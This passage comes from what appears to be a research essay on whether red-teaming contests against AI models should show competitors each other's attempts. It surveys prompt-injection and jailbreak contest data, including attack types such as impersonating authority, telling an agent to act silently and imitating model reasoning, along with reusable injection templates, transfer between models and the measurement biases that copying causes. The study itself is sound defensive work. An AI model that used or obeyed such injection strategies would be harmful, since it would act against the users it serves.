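Dividing by n would be enough to split a fixed reward. The factor of 0.85 also shrinks the total, partly to stop people from reporting one flaw under several names. Electisec, a security firm, argues in a blog post that this doesn't always work. Suppose two people report the same flaw, so each stands to receive 4.25 shares. If one of them reports it again from a second account, there are three reports, and that person's two earn 2 × 2.41, or 4.82 shares. A sole finder who did the same would drop from 10 shares to 8.5. Cheating therefore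 makes sense only for someone who has reason to think a rival has found the same flaw, and visible entries would show whether one has.

The formula suits contests in which people find the same flaw independently. With full visibility, the finder would lose out because the formula applies equally to finders and copiers. If nine rivals copied a sole finder's report, the finder's reward would fall from 13 shares to 0.3, even with the bonus, and each copier would get 0.23 shares for a few minutes' work.

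Other companies have reduced rewards for duplicates less sharply than Code4rena. Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work* gives a formula with 0.9 in place of 0.85. In its example, which has a $30,000 pool, a high-risk flaw is worth about $8,950 to a sole finder and $2,400 to each of three finders. Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* describes a contest between AI auditing agents in which a high-risk flaw starts at 16 points and loses one point for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. A single copy reduces the finder's points by about 6% under that rule, compared with 58% of the shares under Code4rena's. But Nethermind's rule also gives the copier almost the full reward.

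An organiser who displays attempts could avoid this trade-off by paying the full prize to the first competitor to find an attack and nothing to those who copy it, since the website would record who came first. Competitors would still have a reason to hide near-misses, and the judges would have to decide how different an attack must be to count as new.

### The shortest-prompt award

Nasr and colleagues' contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, rewarded short prompts. On each challenge, the competitor with the shortest successful prompt won $200, and rivals could "steal" the award by finding a shorter one. A success also scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used (tokens are the fragments of text that language models process), and the top seven scorers won between $250 and $8,000.

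Nasr and colleagues don't say whether rivals could read the leading prompt or see only its length. The interface they describe showed competitors their own attempts, the agent's actions and the result, and they mention no way to read anyone else's prompt. A competitor who could read the leading prompt might take the $200 by deleting a word, while one who knew only that the record was 60 tokens would know a break that short was possible but would still have to find one.

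Either way, the rule encourages people to submit late, because a short prompt submitted on the first day gives rivals a target and plenty of time to beat it. Cutting a 60-token attack to 59 tokens reveals no new weakness, although Nasr and colleagues say they penalised length to encourage innovation. The scoring partly corrects for this, because trimming a token adds one point while a 60-token break on a new challenge adds 4,940. Anyone competing for the larger prizes would therefore do better to move on to a challenge they haven't broken.

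## How much do attacks on AI models already resemble one another?

Programmers who could read each other's entries converged on the same solutions, both in TopCoder's open group and in the MATLAB contests. Whether red-teamers would do the same depends partly on how similar their attacks already are. If competitors use the same few ideas without reading each other's attempts, keeping attempts secret would preserve less variety than the code contests suggest.

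The most detailed evidence comes from the first round of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into types, searched the successful ones for near-identical wording, and reran some of those on other models. Competitors had many ideas in common, but the templates that worked in the most scenarios each came from a single person.

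### Twenty-seven types of attack

To find the types, the researchers had a language model describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters. The same model then summarised the clusters, another model shortened the list, and the researchers checked the result by hand. They ended up with 27 types, such as claiming urgency, impersonating someone in authority and imitating the target model's own reasoning. The average attempt belongs to four types.

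They counted a claimed legitimate reason for the harmful action in 51% of attempts, an instruction to the agent to act silently in 44%, and impersonation of the user or an authority in 41%. Emotional appeals and switches between languages each appeared in fewer than 1%. By the concentration index from the TopCoder experiment, the labels are about as concentrated as if competitors had used 14 types of attack equally often.

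That number isn't comparable with TopCoder's, because Boudreau and Lakhani counted each exact combination of techniques as a separate approach. There are 17,550 ways to choose four types out of 27, so attacks that use common types can still differ greatly.

Success rates also differ little between types of attack. For 24 of the 27 types, between 3.0% and 4.3% of attempts succeeded. Imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but only about 5% of attempts used it. Arguing for a legitimate reason, the most popular type, succeeded 3.5% of the time. With differences this small, competitors would have gained little by concentrating on the most successful type.

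These rates are rough. One person can make thousands of attempts of the same type, and Dziemian and colleagues kept these in the data because they saw no clear way to correct for them. Giving each attempt several labels also blurs the differences between types. Still, if the type matters this little, most of what a competitor could learn from seeing a successful attempt must be in its details.

### Breaks rise faster than discoveries

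On every model, the number of breaks grew almost in a straight line as competitors made more attempts. This doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses, because many breaks can exploit the same one. In the earlier example of a model with 20 weaknesses, the number of breaks would keep rising as attempts continued, but the number of different weaknesses found would level off at 20.

The count also includes near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text, target model and scenario were all identical to another's. An attack counted again if one word changed or if the same text was used on a second model. New scenarios were also added during the contest, which gave old attacks more settings in which they could succeed.

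Several models' lines became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues tentatively suggest that someone found an effective strategy and competitors then reused it. They link the steep stretches for two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, to templates that worked in many scenarios. But a line could also steepen because a skilled competitor had switched to that model. An organiser could distinguish these explanations by checking how many people made the breaks in a steep stretch and how similar those breaks were.

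### Who reused the templates?

To find the templates, Dziemian and colleagues turned each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and linked attacks whose lists were very similar. They kept linked groups that covered at least three scenarios, and described five:

| Idea behind the template | Breaks | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is a simulation with special controls | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
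| A formal document replaces the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Eye-catching formatting presents new high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| An invented setting changes how the model reads its rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless material comes first, then the instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

One competitor reused the simulation template from task to task, and it worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios with only small changes. Competitors evidently reuse their own attacks, so a contest can fill up with near-identical successful attacks even if nobody reads a rival's work.

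Although the template had a wide reach, the five groups contain only 117 breaks. That is 1.4% of the total, or 4.4% if the search covered only the 2,679 attacks kept for later tests; the description allows either reading. The method would also miss people who used almost the same words in a single scenario, so these figures don't show how much repetition there was overall.

They also can't show how often people would copy one another. It isn't established whether competitors in that round could read each other's attempts, so the four single-person groups might reflect secrecy, or competitors who preferred their own ideas. The nine people in the fifth group might have shared tips, read the same article or had the same idea separately. Dziemian and colleagues caution that people may have reached similar templates because they were familiar with known techniques. But anyone who could read the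 simulation template would have had a good starting point for half the contest.

The amount of self-copying also matters because a few people made most of the attempts. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and breaks. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other 414 participants. The variety in the data therefore depends heavily on the habits of 50 people, and a visible template that changed what even ten of them tried could noticeably reduce it.

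The 2025 agent contest had similar results. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, competitors tailored most attacks to a particular model and task, but a significant minority worked in many places with minimal changes. The researchers linked attacks on different tasks if their similarity exceeded 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, a stricter threshold than the Arena's 0.8. They then looked for groups of linked attacks that covered at least five tasks and two models. One template worked on 58% of all tasks tested with one of Google's models, and on 33% with models from two other companies. They don't report how many people wrote each group, so the Arena's finding about single authors can't be checked against this contest.

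### Attacks that work on other models

An attack on one AI model may well work on another, whereas a program written for one TopCoder problem is usually useless for the next. Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer by trying each of the 2,679 successful attacks in their sample on all 13 models in the contest and on two others.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken it worked in 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked in 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models, but in only 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none against Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, too, attacks transferred better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

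CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that work on many models may exploit weaknesses common to how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the comparison between attacks that beat Opus and attacks that beat weaker models is flawed. Competitors broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, so the attacks that beat it cover far fewer scenarios. If those 13 were the easiest, attacks in them would work well on other models too. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would be fairer. Some competitors probably also broke Opus by adapting attacks that had already worked on weaker models.

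How much a competitor gains from seeing a successful attack depends on which model the attack beat. Copying an attack that beat the strongest model could quickly earn points against most of the others, while copying one that beat a weak model would help little against the strongest.

An organiser doesn't need to reward competitors for trying a known attack on every model, because it can learn almost everything those copies would show more cheaply by running its own tests. Dziemian and colleagues made nearly 40,000 test runs after the contest without paying anyone to copy an attack.

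### Where the comparison with code breaks down

A break mostly either counts or doesn't, without the precise score a TopCoder program gets. But the verdicts of the Arena's two judges also show which attempts partly succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also met the remaining criteria, such as concealing the attack. The other 47% were near-misses. Opus took the action far less often, but only 24% of those cases met the remaining criteria, so there were about three near-misses for every break. A competitor who could read these near-misses would have had a half-finished attack to work on.

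Results also vary when someone runs the same attack again. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when repeated on a model they had already broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, about the same share as on some much weaker models. By contrast, a program that sorts gene segments correctly once should do so every time it runs on them.

Copying attacks and learning from failures are both less dependable when attacks work only some of the time. Someone who copies an attack that works half the time may fail on the first try and wrongly decide that it no longer works. With five tries, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. A visible log would be more useful if the organiser ran each promising attack several times and displayed the success rate.

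A developer has to fix every serious weakness, so one excellent entry in a competition isn't enough. According to CAISI, one of the field's unsolved problems is how to cover "the enormous space of possible natural language attacks" efficiently.

A task that looks narrow can have many solutions. In a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, two companies that host security challenges, some teams solved the final task without using the feature the designers had built for it. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) explain in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that they accepted these solutions because they judged only the outcome. If competitors could have read the first solution, some might never have looked for another.

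### Ideas from outside the contest

A closed red-teaming contest is never as closed as TopCoder's was, because red-teamers arrive with techniques they have read about or used elsewhere. Competitors in TopCoder's closed contest had to devise their own solutions to an unfamiliar puzzle.

Of the 217 active players in the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest, about 98% solved the introductory task but only 34% solved the last. Bozdemir and colleagues attribute the success on easier tasks to widely known techniques. The 98% is high partly because they counted people as active only if they had solved something. But 158 of the 217 got their first solution within an hour of starting a task, which suggests most weren't working everything out from scratch.

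Imitating a model's internal reasoning is one attack idea that has recurred. In spring 2025 it was already a common strategy in the agent contest, which OpenAI co-sponsored, and by late 2025 it had the highest success rate of the Arena's 27 types. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team credited GPT-Red with discovering this technique as a whole new class of attack. GPT-Red's version was elaborate, but competitors had been using the basic idea for more than a year.

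This may have been an independent discovery, or GPT-Red may have learned the idea from text about earlier attacks. In either case, attackers that couldn't see each other's attempts arrived at the same technique. When competitors already have the same ideas, hiding attempts during a contest can't make their attacks more varied. It can only stop them from sharing new ideas and the detailed wording of attacks, and in the Arena the wording seems to have mattered more than the type of attack.

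### Automated attackers also narrow their search

Researchers have measured loss of variety more directly in AI models that attack other models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model by rewarding it only when its attack worked. Over 24 updates, the share of tasks it broke on the first try rose from almost nothing to 58–81% across three runs. The average difference between its attacks on the same task fell by 37–39%, and the share of attack pairs that were near-duplicates rose from under 5% to 13–21%.

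Attacks that presented a forbidden request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end. The attacker had in effect copied its own successes, much as whoever wrote the Arena's simulation template did.

Part of the fall in variety may come from the measurement, because the attacks became longer and the software that compared them tends to rate long texts as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28% to 32%, though this estimate is less certain. Software also sorted the attacks into families, and no human checked the sorting.

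The three runs never shared attacks, yet the same family of attacks ended up with the largest share of successes in each (79%, 63% and 32%). Competitors who use the same AI tool might also converge on similar attacks without seeing each other's work. However, the runs used small models making one-message attacks, and people can change tools or give them different instructions.

The variety of attacks also depends on the targets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers trained against a single model often settled on a few kinds of attack. Training against many models with different strengths encouraged them to look for each model's weakness. A contest with varied targets may therefore keep attacks more varied, whether or not attempts are visible, provided that no single template beats every target.

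Rewarding attacks for being different does not always work. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that automated attackers could satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for dissimilar attacks slightly reduced success on familiar targets but raised it on new ones. With some settings, it made training collapse. Human competitors paid for difference would presumably also learn to reword attacks, so an organiser would have to compare the ideas behind attacks as well as their words.

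Variety also doesn't guarantee success. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many automated methods. One broke GPT-5.2 on 97.5% of tries with very similar attacks, while a much more varied method succeeded on 11%. High coverage of a list may also reflect the choice of list more than the range of attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes an attack system that used all 12 of its strategies and reached all 9 of its risk categories within 500 successes. Its designers had chosen both lists in advance, so the result can't show how many weaknesses lay outside them.

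### When competitors bring AI agents

An experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes close to testing the value of visible attempts. They gave an AI attacker a fixed number of tries at each task. In one version, every try was independent. In the other, the attacker could see its earlier tries and the target's responses, and revise its attack. With the same number of tries, it broke more tasks when it could see the earlier ones, and the advantage was greatest when it had many tries.

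This supports the earlier calculation about finishing an attack that nearly works. But the attacker read its own attempts, along with feedback from judges that a contest might not display. The experiment measured how many tasks the attacker broke, not how many different ways it found to break them, so it shows the benefit of visibility but doesn't test whether visibility makes attacks less varied.

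AI tools have already changed what one competitor can do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a site that hosts challenges in attacking language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, while those who worked entirely by hand did so 47.6% of the time. Users relied on automation in only about 5% of cases.

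The gap doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. People seldom write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, and Mulla and colleagues identified automation partly by the number of attempts, so the sessions they classed as automated were also the more persistent ones. They give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one. The first figure can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain more attempts than the whole data set. But some sessions clearly ran to hundreds of small variations on one idea, which would fill a public log with near-duplicates.

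By 2026, AI attackers could also compete with people on quality. Wallace and colleagues compared attacks on GPT-5.1 in the Arena's own scenarios. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still, though they note that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses. In the contest scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, an earlier automated search had a 69% success rate, while people collectively succeeded every time. The search produced no strategy that the researchers considered completely new.

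Besides summarising a large log, agents could search it for near-misses, adapt each one to a new scenario and test the results. Wallace and colleagues found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few example attacks, which a public log would supply. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of earlier exercises, finds that examples help human red-teamers judge which results count, whereas agents need detailed descriptions of attack methods.

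Full visibility could widen the lead of people with good agents, who would get more from the same log of earlier attempts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that poor prompting and gaps in people's own knowledge often limited what they achieved with AI help. Agents that directed their own work avoided some of these limits, and some security contests now admit only AI competitors.

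Agents also make copying easier. Half of TopCoder's open group finished with low scores even though its members could copy the leader. An agent could adapt a visible template to every scenario and model in an afternoon, unless its user told it to look for a different attack. If copies earned full points, competitors would have little reason to give that instruction.

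## What does visibility do to the competition's measurements?

Sponsors use red-teaming competitions both to collect attacks and to compare how often each model fails. If competitors can read earlier attempts, the failure rates depend partly on how widely attacks have spread, so a model's results can get worse even if the model hasn't changed.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is only an estimate, and that researchers have to say what it estimates by specifying the attackers, their goals and resources, and what counts as success. One study it criticises reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. But the first method got 392 tries at each request, from which the researchers took the most promising response, and the second got only one. An attack with a 1% chance of working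 on each try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

Visible attempts create the same problem inside a contest. When a newcomer copies the leading attack, the records show one attempt, even though that attack is the best of all the attempts other people have made.

### What copying does to success rates

Suppose competitors working alone break models A and B equally often, in 3% of attempts. Then a successful attack becomes public, and 20% of all later attempts copy it. The attack works 50% of the time on model A and 10% of the time on model B.

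The attack success rate rises to 12.4% against model A (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50%) and to 4.4% against model B (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10%). Model A now looks almost three times as vulnerable as model B. It is more vulnerable to that one attack, but model B may have an equally bad weakness that nobody has published.

Copying can also raise the success rate by reducing the number of failed attempts. In the 2025 agent contest, competitors scored only once for each pairing of a model and a forbidden behaviour, so they had little reason to continue after a success. Someone who would have failed 32 times before succeeding might fail only once with a copied attack.

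Visibility can also distort counts of successful techniques. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an automated attacker that moved to the next model as soon as one attack succeeded. Of the 170 successes that involved a foreign language, 119 used French, but only because the attacker tried French first. In a contest with visible attempts, the first good technique to appear could similarly account for most of the breaks, even if several others would have worked as well.

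If attempts are visible, competitors could also copy the ones that fooled the judge, which would inflate the measured failure rate. If a model truly fails in 3% of attempts and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the rest as successes, the measured rate is about 4%. If copying raises that 1% to 5%, the measured rate is nearly 8%. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are models that people can trick, so competitors who want points might well do this, knowingly or not.

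### Models that join late

If a model joins a contest after an attack has become public, competitors can use that attack against it from the start. Suppose model A received 5,000 attempts before the attack became public, of which 3% succeeded, and 5,000 afterwards, of which 12.4% succeeded. The overall attack success rate against model A is 7.7%. An equally robust model that joined on the day of publication would finish with a rate of 12.4%.

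Competitors learn from their own attempts even when they can't see anyone else's. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent contest late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then competitors had attacks of their own to reuse, and prizes for speed and for first breaks may have drawn the best competitors to a new target. If competitors had also been able to use each other's attacks, o3's disadvantage would presumably have been larger.

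A model that joins a competition late can look better on other measures. GPT-5.1 joined the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena only for the last wave, and Dziemian and colleagues note that the attack success rate against it and the share of scenarios in which competitors broke it come from that wave alone. Competitors might have broken it in more scenarios with more time.

Comparing all models over the same final week can introduce a different bias. If competitors can score only once for each pairing of model and behaviour, they will already have broken the older models on the easy behaviours. Their final-week attempts on those models will be at the hardest behaviours, while the easy ones will still be unbroken on the new model. A fairer comparison would use only behaviours that a competitor hadn't yet broken on either model.

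Reuse also affects measurements of how well attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues caution that competitors' habit of adapting attacks "may inflate transferability observations". When someone perfects an attack on an easy model and then uses it to break a harder one, that attack is bound to work on both. With full visibility, many more attacks would be developed this way.

The same contest gives some reason to trust comparisons between models. The order of the models by break rate stayed largely the same throughout, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on models with more attackers. But the order can stay the same while the gaps change a lot, and the number of attackers is a weak measure of effort when a few people made most of the attempts. The contest also isn't known to have shown competitors their rivals'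 attempts, so its stable ranking isn't evidence that rankings would stay stable if it had.

### Attempts and hours to the first break

Organisers can also measure how many attack strategies a model withstands. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use for time until death or relapse. It records how many strategies an attacker tries before the first success on each harmful task, and stops counting at a fixed limit if none works. It then plots a curve of the share of tasks broken within one strategy, two strategies and so on. Two models that competitors eventually break equally often can have very different curves.

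In a contest, "first break" could mean each competitor's first or the first by anyone. Suppose 100 competitors would each need about 50 attempts to break a model alone. Ten of them break it that way, their attack becomes public, and the other 90 need two attempts each. The average number of attempts to each competitor's first break is then (10 × 50 + 90 × 2) / 100, or 6.8, which reflects how soon the attack became public more than how hard the model is to break.

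The first break of a model by anyone is a safer measurement, because competitors have no earlier successful attack on that model to copy. But they can still build on breaks of other models or on each other's near-misses, as in the earlier example of an attack that needs five improvements.

Survival analysis usually handles people who leave a study early by censoring, which means counting their time until they left and nothing after it. An organiser could likewise count each competitor's time only until they first open someone else's attempt. This works only if the people who look are typical. If competitors look when they are stuck, the analysis stops counting the slow ones early, and the model will seem easier to break than it is.

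Hours are harder to count than attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic estimated the hours people spent attacking its classifiers in an earlier bug bounty. The researchers divided time into short blocks, counted the blocks in which a participant was active, and chose the block length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey. They warn that people may have overstated their hours. In an open contest, the activity log could undercount hours, because a competitor might read other people's attempts for three hours and then send one message. The total should also include the hours other people spent on those attempts.

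### Estimating the weaknesses nobody has found

When searchers work independently, the overlap between their finds can show roughly how much they have all missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose an organiser divides competitors into two groups that can't see each other's work. One group finds 30 weaknesses and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The first group had already found half of the second group's list, so it has probably found about half of everything. The estimated total is

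30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

The groups have found 42 different weaknesses between them, which leaves about 18.

If the second group can read the first group's attempts and copies some of them, the overlap might rise to 20. The estimate then falls to 30 × 24 / 20, or 36. The groups have found 34 different weaknesses, so only two seem to remain. But the estimate fell because of the copying, and the system still has as many weaknesses as before.

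Visibility can also make the estimate too high. If the organiser shows every attempt but pays only for new weaknesses, the second group will avoid the first group's finds. An overlap of two would give an estimate of 360 weaknesses.

Even when the groups are kept apart, the estimate tends to be too low, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy weaknesses, each of which a group finds with 90% probability, and 40 hard ones, each of which it finds with 15% probability. Each group finds 24 on average, including about 17 that the other group also finds. The estimate is then about 34, although there are 60 weaknesses. It is therefore best treated as a minimum, especially as red-teamers tend to arrive knowing the same techniques.

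The lists also have to be accurate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows what happens when one list is complete and the other contains mistakes. If the first list contains all 60 real weaknesses, and only 18 of the 24 entries on the second are genuine, the estimate is 60 × 24 / 18, or 80, which is 20 too high. The estimate is also too high if the organiser fails to notice that two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness.

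The TopCoder experiment allows a rough try at this with real data. Its three groups used 27, 25 and 19 approaches, with 56 different ones overall, and no group could see another's work. If every approach was equally likely to occur to people, and N is the number within their reach, the expected number found is

N × [1 − (1 − 27/N)(1 − 25/N)(1 − 19/N)].

This equals 56 when N is a little over 100, so the 733 people who signed up missed nearly half of the approaches. They probably missed more, because some approaches were far more popular than others. Sharing inside the open group doesn't spoil the calculation, because only the groups need to be independent of each other. A red-teaming organiser could likewise let people share freely within each of two separate groups.

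Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several inspectors have read it. Security researchers have started to use it with AI too. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents' incomplete logs and cites a tool that estimates how complete language models' security audits of web applications are. Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for a jailbreaking contest.

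### The Good-Turing estimate

An organiser with only one group can use the weaknesses that turned up just once. If competitors keep finding things that nobody has found before, there are probably more to come. If they have found everything many times over, there are probably few left. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this:

chance that the next try finds something new ≈ things found exactly once / number of tries

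*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this from ecology to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of semi-random inputs. It treated each route an input could take through the code as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 routes, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would find a new route was 447 / 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000.

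A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many species remain undiscovered by squaring the number found once and dividing by twice the number found twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 447 routes once and 70 twice, so the formula gives 447² / (2 × 70), or about 1,430 more routes, for a total of roughly 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than the later one, but it correctly indicated that the search was far from finished.

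Copying would distort both formulas' estimates, because it turns weaknesses found once into weaknesses found twice. Suppose a contest produces 1,000 breaks that exploit 40 weaknesses, ten of them found once and five found twice. The estimated chance that the next break reveals a new weakness is about 1%, and Chao1 predicts ten more weaknesses. If competitors can see the breaks, and someone copies eight of the ten whose weaknesses had been found only once, the estimated chance falls to 0.2% and Chao1 predicts less than one more weakness.

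The estimates might survive some copying. Böhme's fuzzer also didn't sample at random. It built new inputs from earlier ones that had produced interesting results, much as competitors would with visible attempts, and the estimates were still fairly accurate across six programs. But a fuzzer changes its inputs to find new routes through a program, while a competitor who earns points for every break may want to repeat one that already worked. Böhme's method also made at least one forecast that was far too low. Ten minutes into the test, it predicted that the share of code tested would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but the share rose to 83.3%. A new technique could make a contest's forecast too low in the same way. Researchers still disagree about these methods, so *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a study of when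 to trust them.

Even if every attempt in a competition fails, the results put an upper bound on the attack success rate. If the n attempts were independent, that bound is about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 attempts. But if the 3,000 attempts are small variations on 100 ideas that competitors took from one another, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent attempts, and the bound is closer to 3%. It also applies only to the kinds of attack that people tried.

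### The case for a more realistic test

People who attack deployed models constantly copy each other, so copying in a competition is not always contamination. If an organiser wants to know how well a model will withstand attacks once it is on sale, a contest that bans sharing could overstate its resistance.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built their test of AI models around shared techniques. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where people trade methods, and ran the same 1,500 combinations on each of the main models. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from components that tend to work. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons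 or hacking.

Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set was half the size but contained 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Knowing what usually works therefore made attacks on both models far more successful, and the ratio of Grok's total to Gemini's fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Grok still had more universal jailbreaks than Gemini, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted both sets. For these models, at least, better-informed attackers changed the size of the differences more than the ranking.

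The 2025 agent contest shows a similar gap in success rates between searching for an attack and already having one. During the contest, between 1.5% and 6.5% of chats with each model led to a break. When the researchers later tested models with a selection of the contest's best attacks, a single try broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries broke nearly all of them on most models. The second set of figures matters more to anyone deploying a model after such attacks have spread.

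Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, as security engineers have done for more than a century. Their automated attack on one defence succeeded 76% of the time without details of the defence's design and 95% of the time with full details. They recommend giving human red-teamers the details of any defences too. However, an organiser could reveal how a defence works without revealing what other attackers have tried.

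An open contest can also exaggerate the danger. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks rather than copying them exactly, because developers quickly block wordings that circulate widely. If a contest leaves its models unchanged while everyone reuses a published attack, competitors face an easier target than attackers outside the contest would. Dziemian and colleagues gave competitors more information than most real attackers have, and they regard even their own figures as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

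### Choosing a measure and keeping the records

A realistic contest and an independent one answer different questions, so an organiser should decide which answer it needs before choosing what to display.

| Question | Suitable measure | What visible attempts do to it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does someone working alone succeed? | Success rate before a competitor reads other people's attempts | Later attempts usually make it too high |
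| How long would a model last against people who share attacks? | Total attempts and hours before anyone's first break | Make it more realistic, if the model gets the updates it would get in use |
| Which of two models is more robust? | The same attacks, run equally often on both | Change which attacks are available to run |
| How many weaknesses remain? | Overlap between separate groups, or the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates | Copying makes the answer too low; avoiding known attacks can make it too high |
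| How broad was the search? | Number of different weaknesses found for a given number of attempts | Copies use up attempts and add no weaknesses |

Researchers who build automated attackers already measure breadth separately. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) counts how many queries an attacker needs to find each further unique success, because an attacker can score well by repeating a single attack. Timm and colleagues instead discount successes that share components. Suppose ten equally good attacks each combine three components, and any two attacks have two components in common. Each pair then shares two of its four distinct components, an overlap of 0.5. Timm and colleagues' formula counts these ten attacks as 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8 separate attacks, whereas it would count ten attacks with no shared components as ten.

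To make such corrections, an organiser needs a detailed record of every attempt, including failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in fine detail, which is why they had to run new experiments for their own paper. A contest should record each attempt's full text, time, competitor, exact model version, judge's verdict and any later correction. It should also record which other attempts the competitor had already opened, which Kaggle's data did not show. The organiser could then separate attempts made before and after reading others' attempts, and exclude probable copies when measuring the overlap between groups.

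A record of which attempts each competitor opened won't capture tips shared on Discord. It will also be of little use for a competitor whose AI agent opens all 100,000 attempts in the first hour, since any later attack could draw on any of them. To work around this, the organiser could choose some competitors at random and never show them anyone else's attempts. Their results would give an estimate of how people perform when working alone, which could be compared with everyone else's results on the same models in the same weeks.

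## Who else learns from a visible attempt?

An organiser who shows a break to hundreds of competitors also shows it to anyone who signed up only to read. Those readers then have a working method for making an AI system misbehave, and companies may be selling that system, or a closely related one, while the contest runs. Sharing the winning program from TopCoder carried less risk, because nobody could do much harm with a program that sorted gene segments.

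People use jailbreaks for serious harm. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Anthropic has published three reports on misuse of its models since March 2025. According to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026), the latest covers spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda and a blocked request for help applying for a grant to research how to make a virus spread more easily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't trace any attacker's method to a contest, so any estimate of how much a public log would add to such misuse is a judgement.

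The result of an attempt is sometimes more dangerous than the text of the attack. In a prompt-injection contest the result is usually harmless, such as an agent marking an invented email as read, while in a biology contest it could be the instructions that the safeguards are meant to withhold. The organiser could hide the model's answers and show only the attacks, but competitors would then find it harder to tell which failed attacks nearly worked.

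### How far a break can travel

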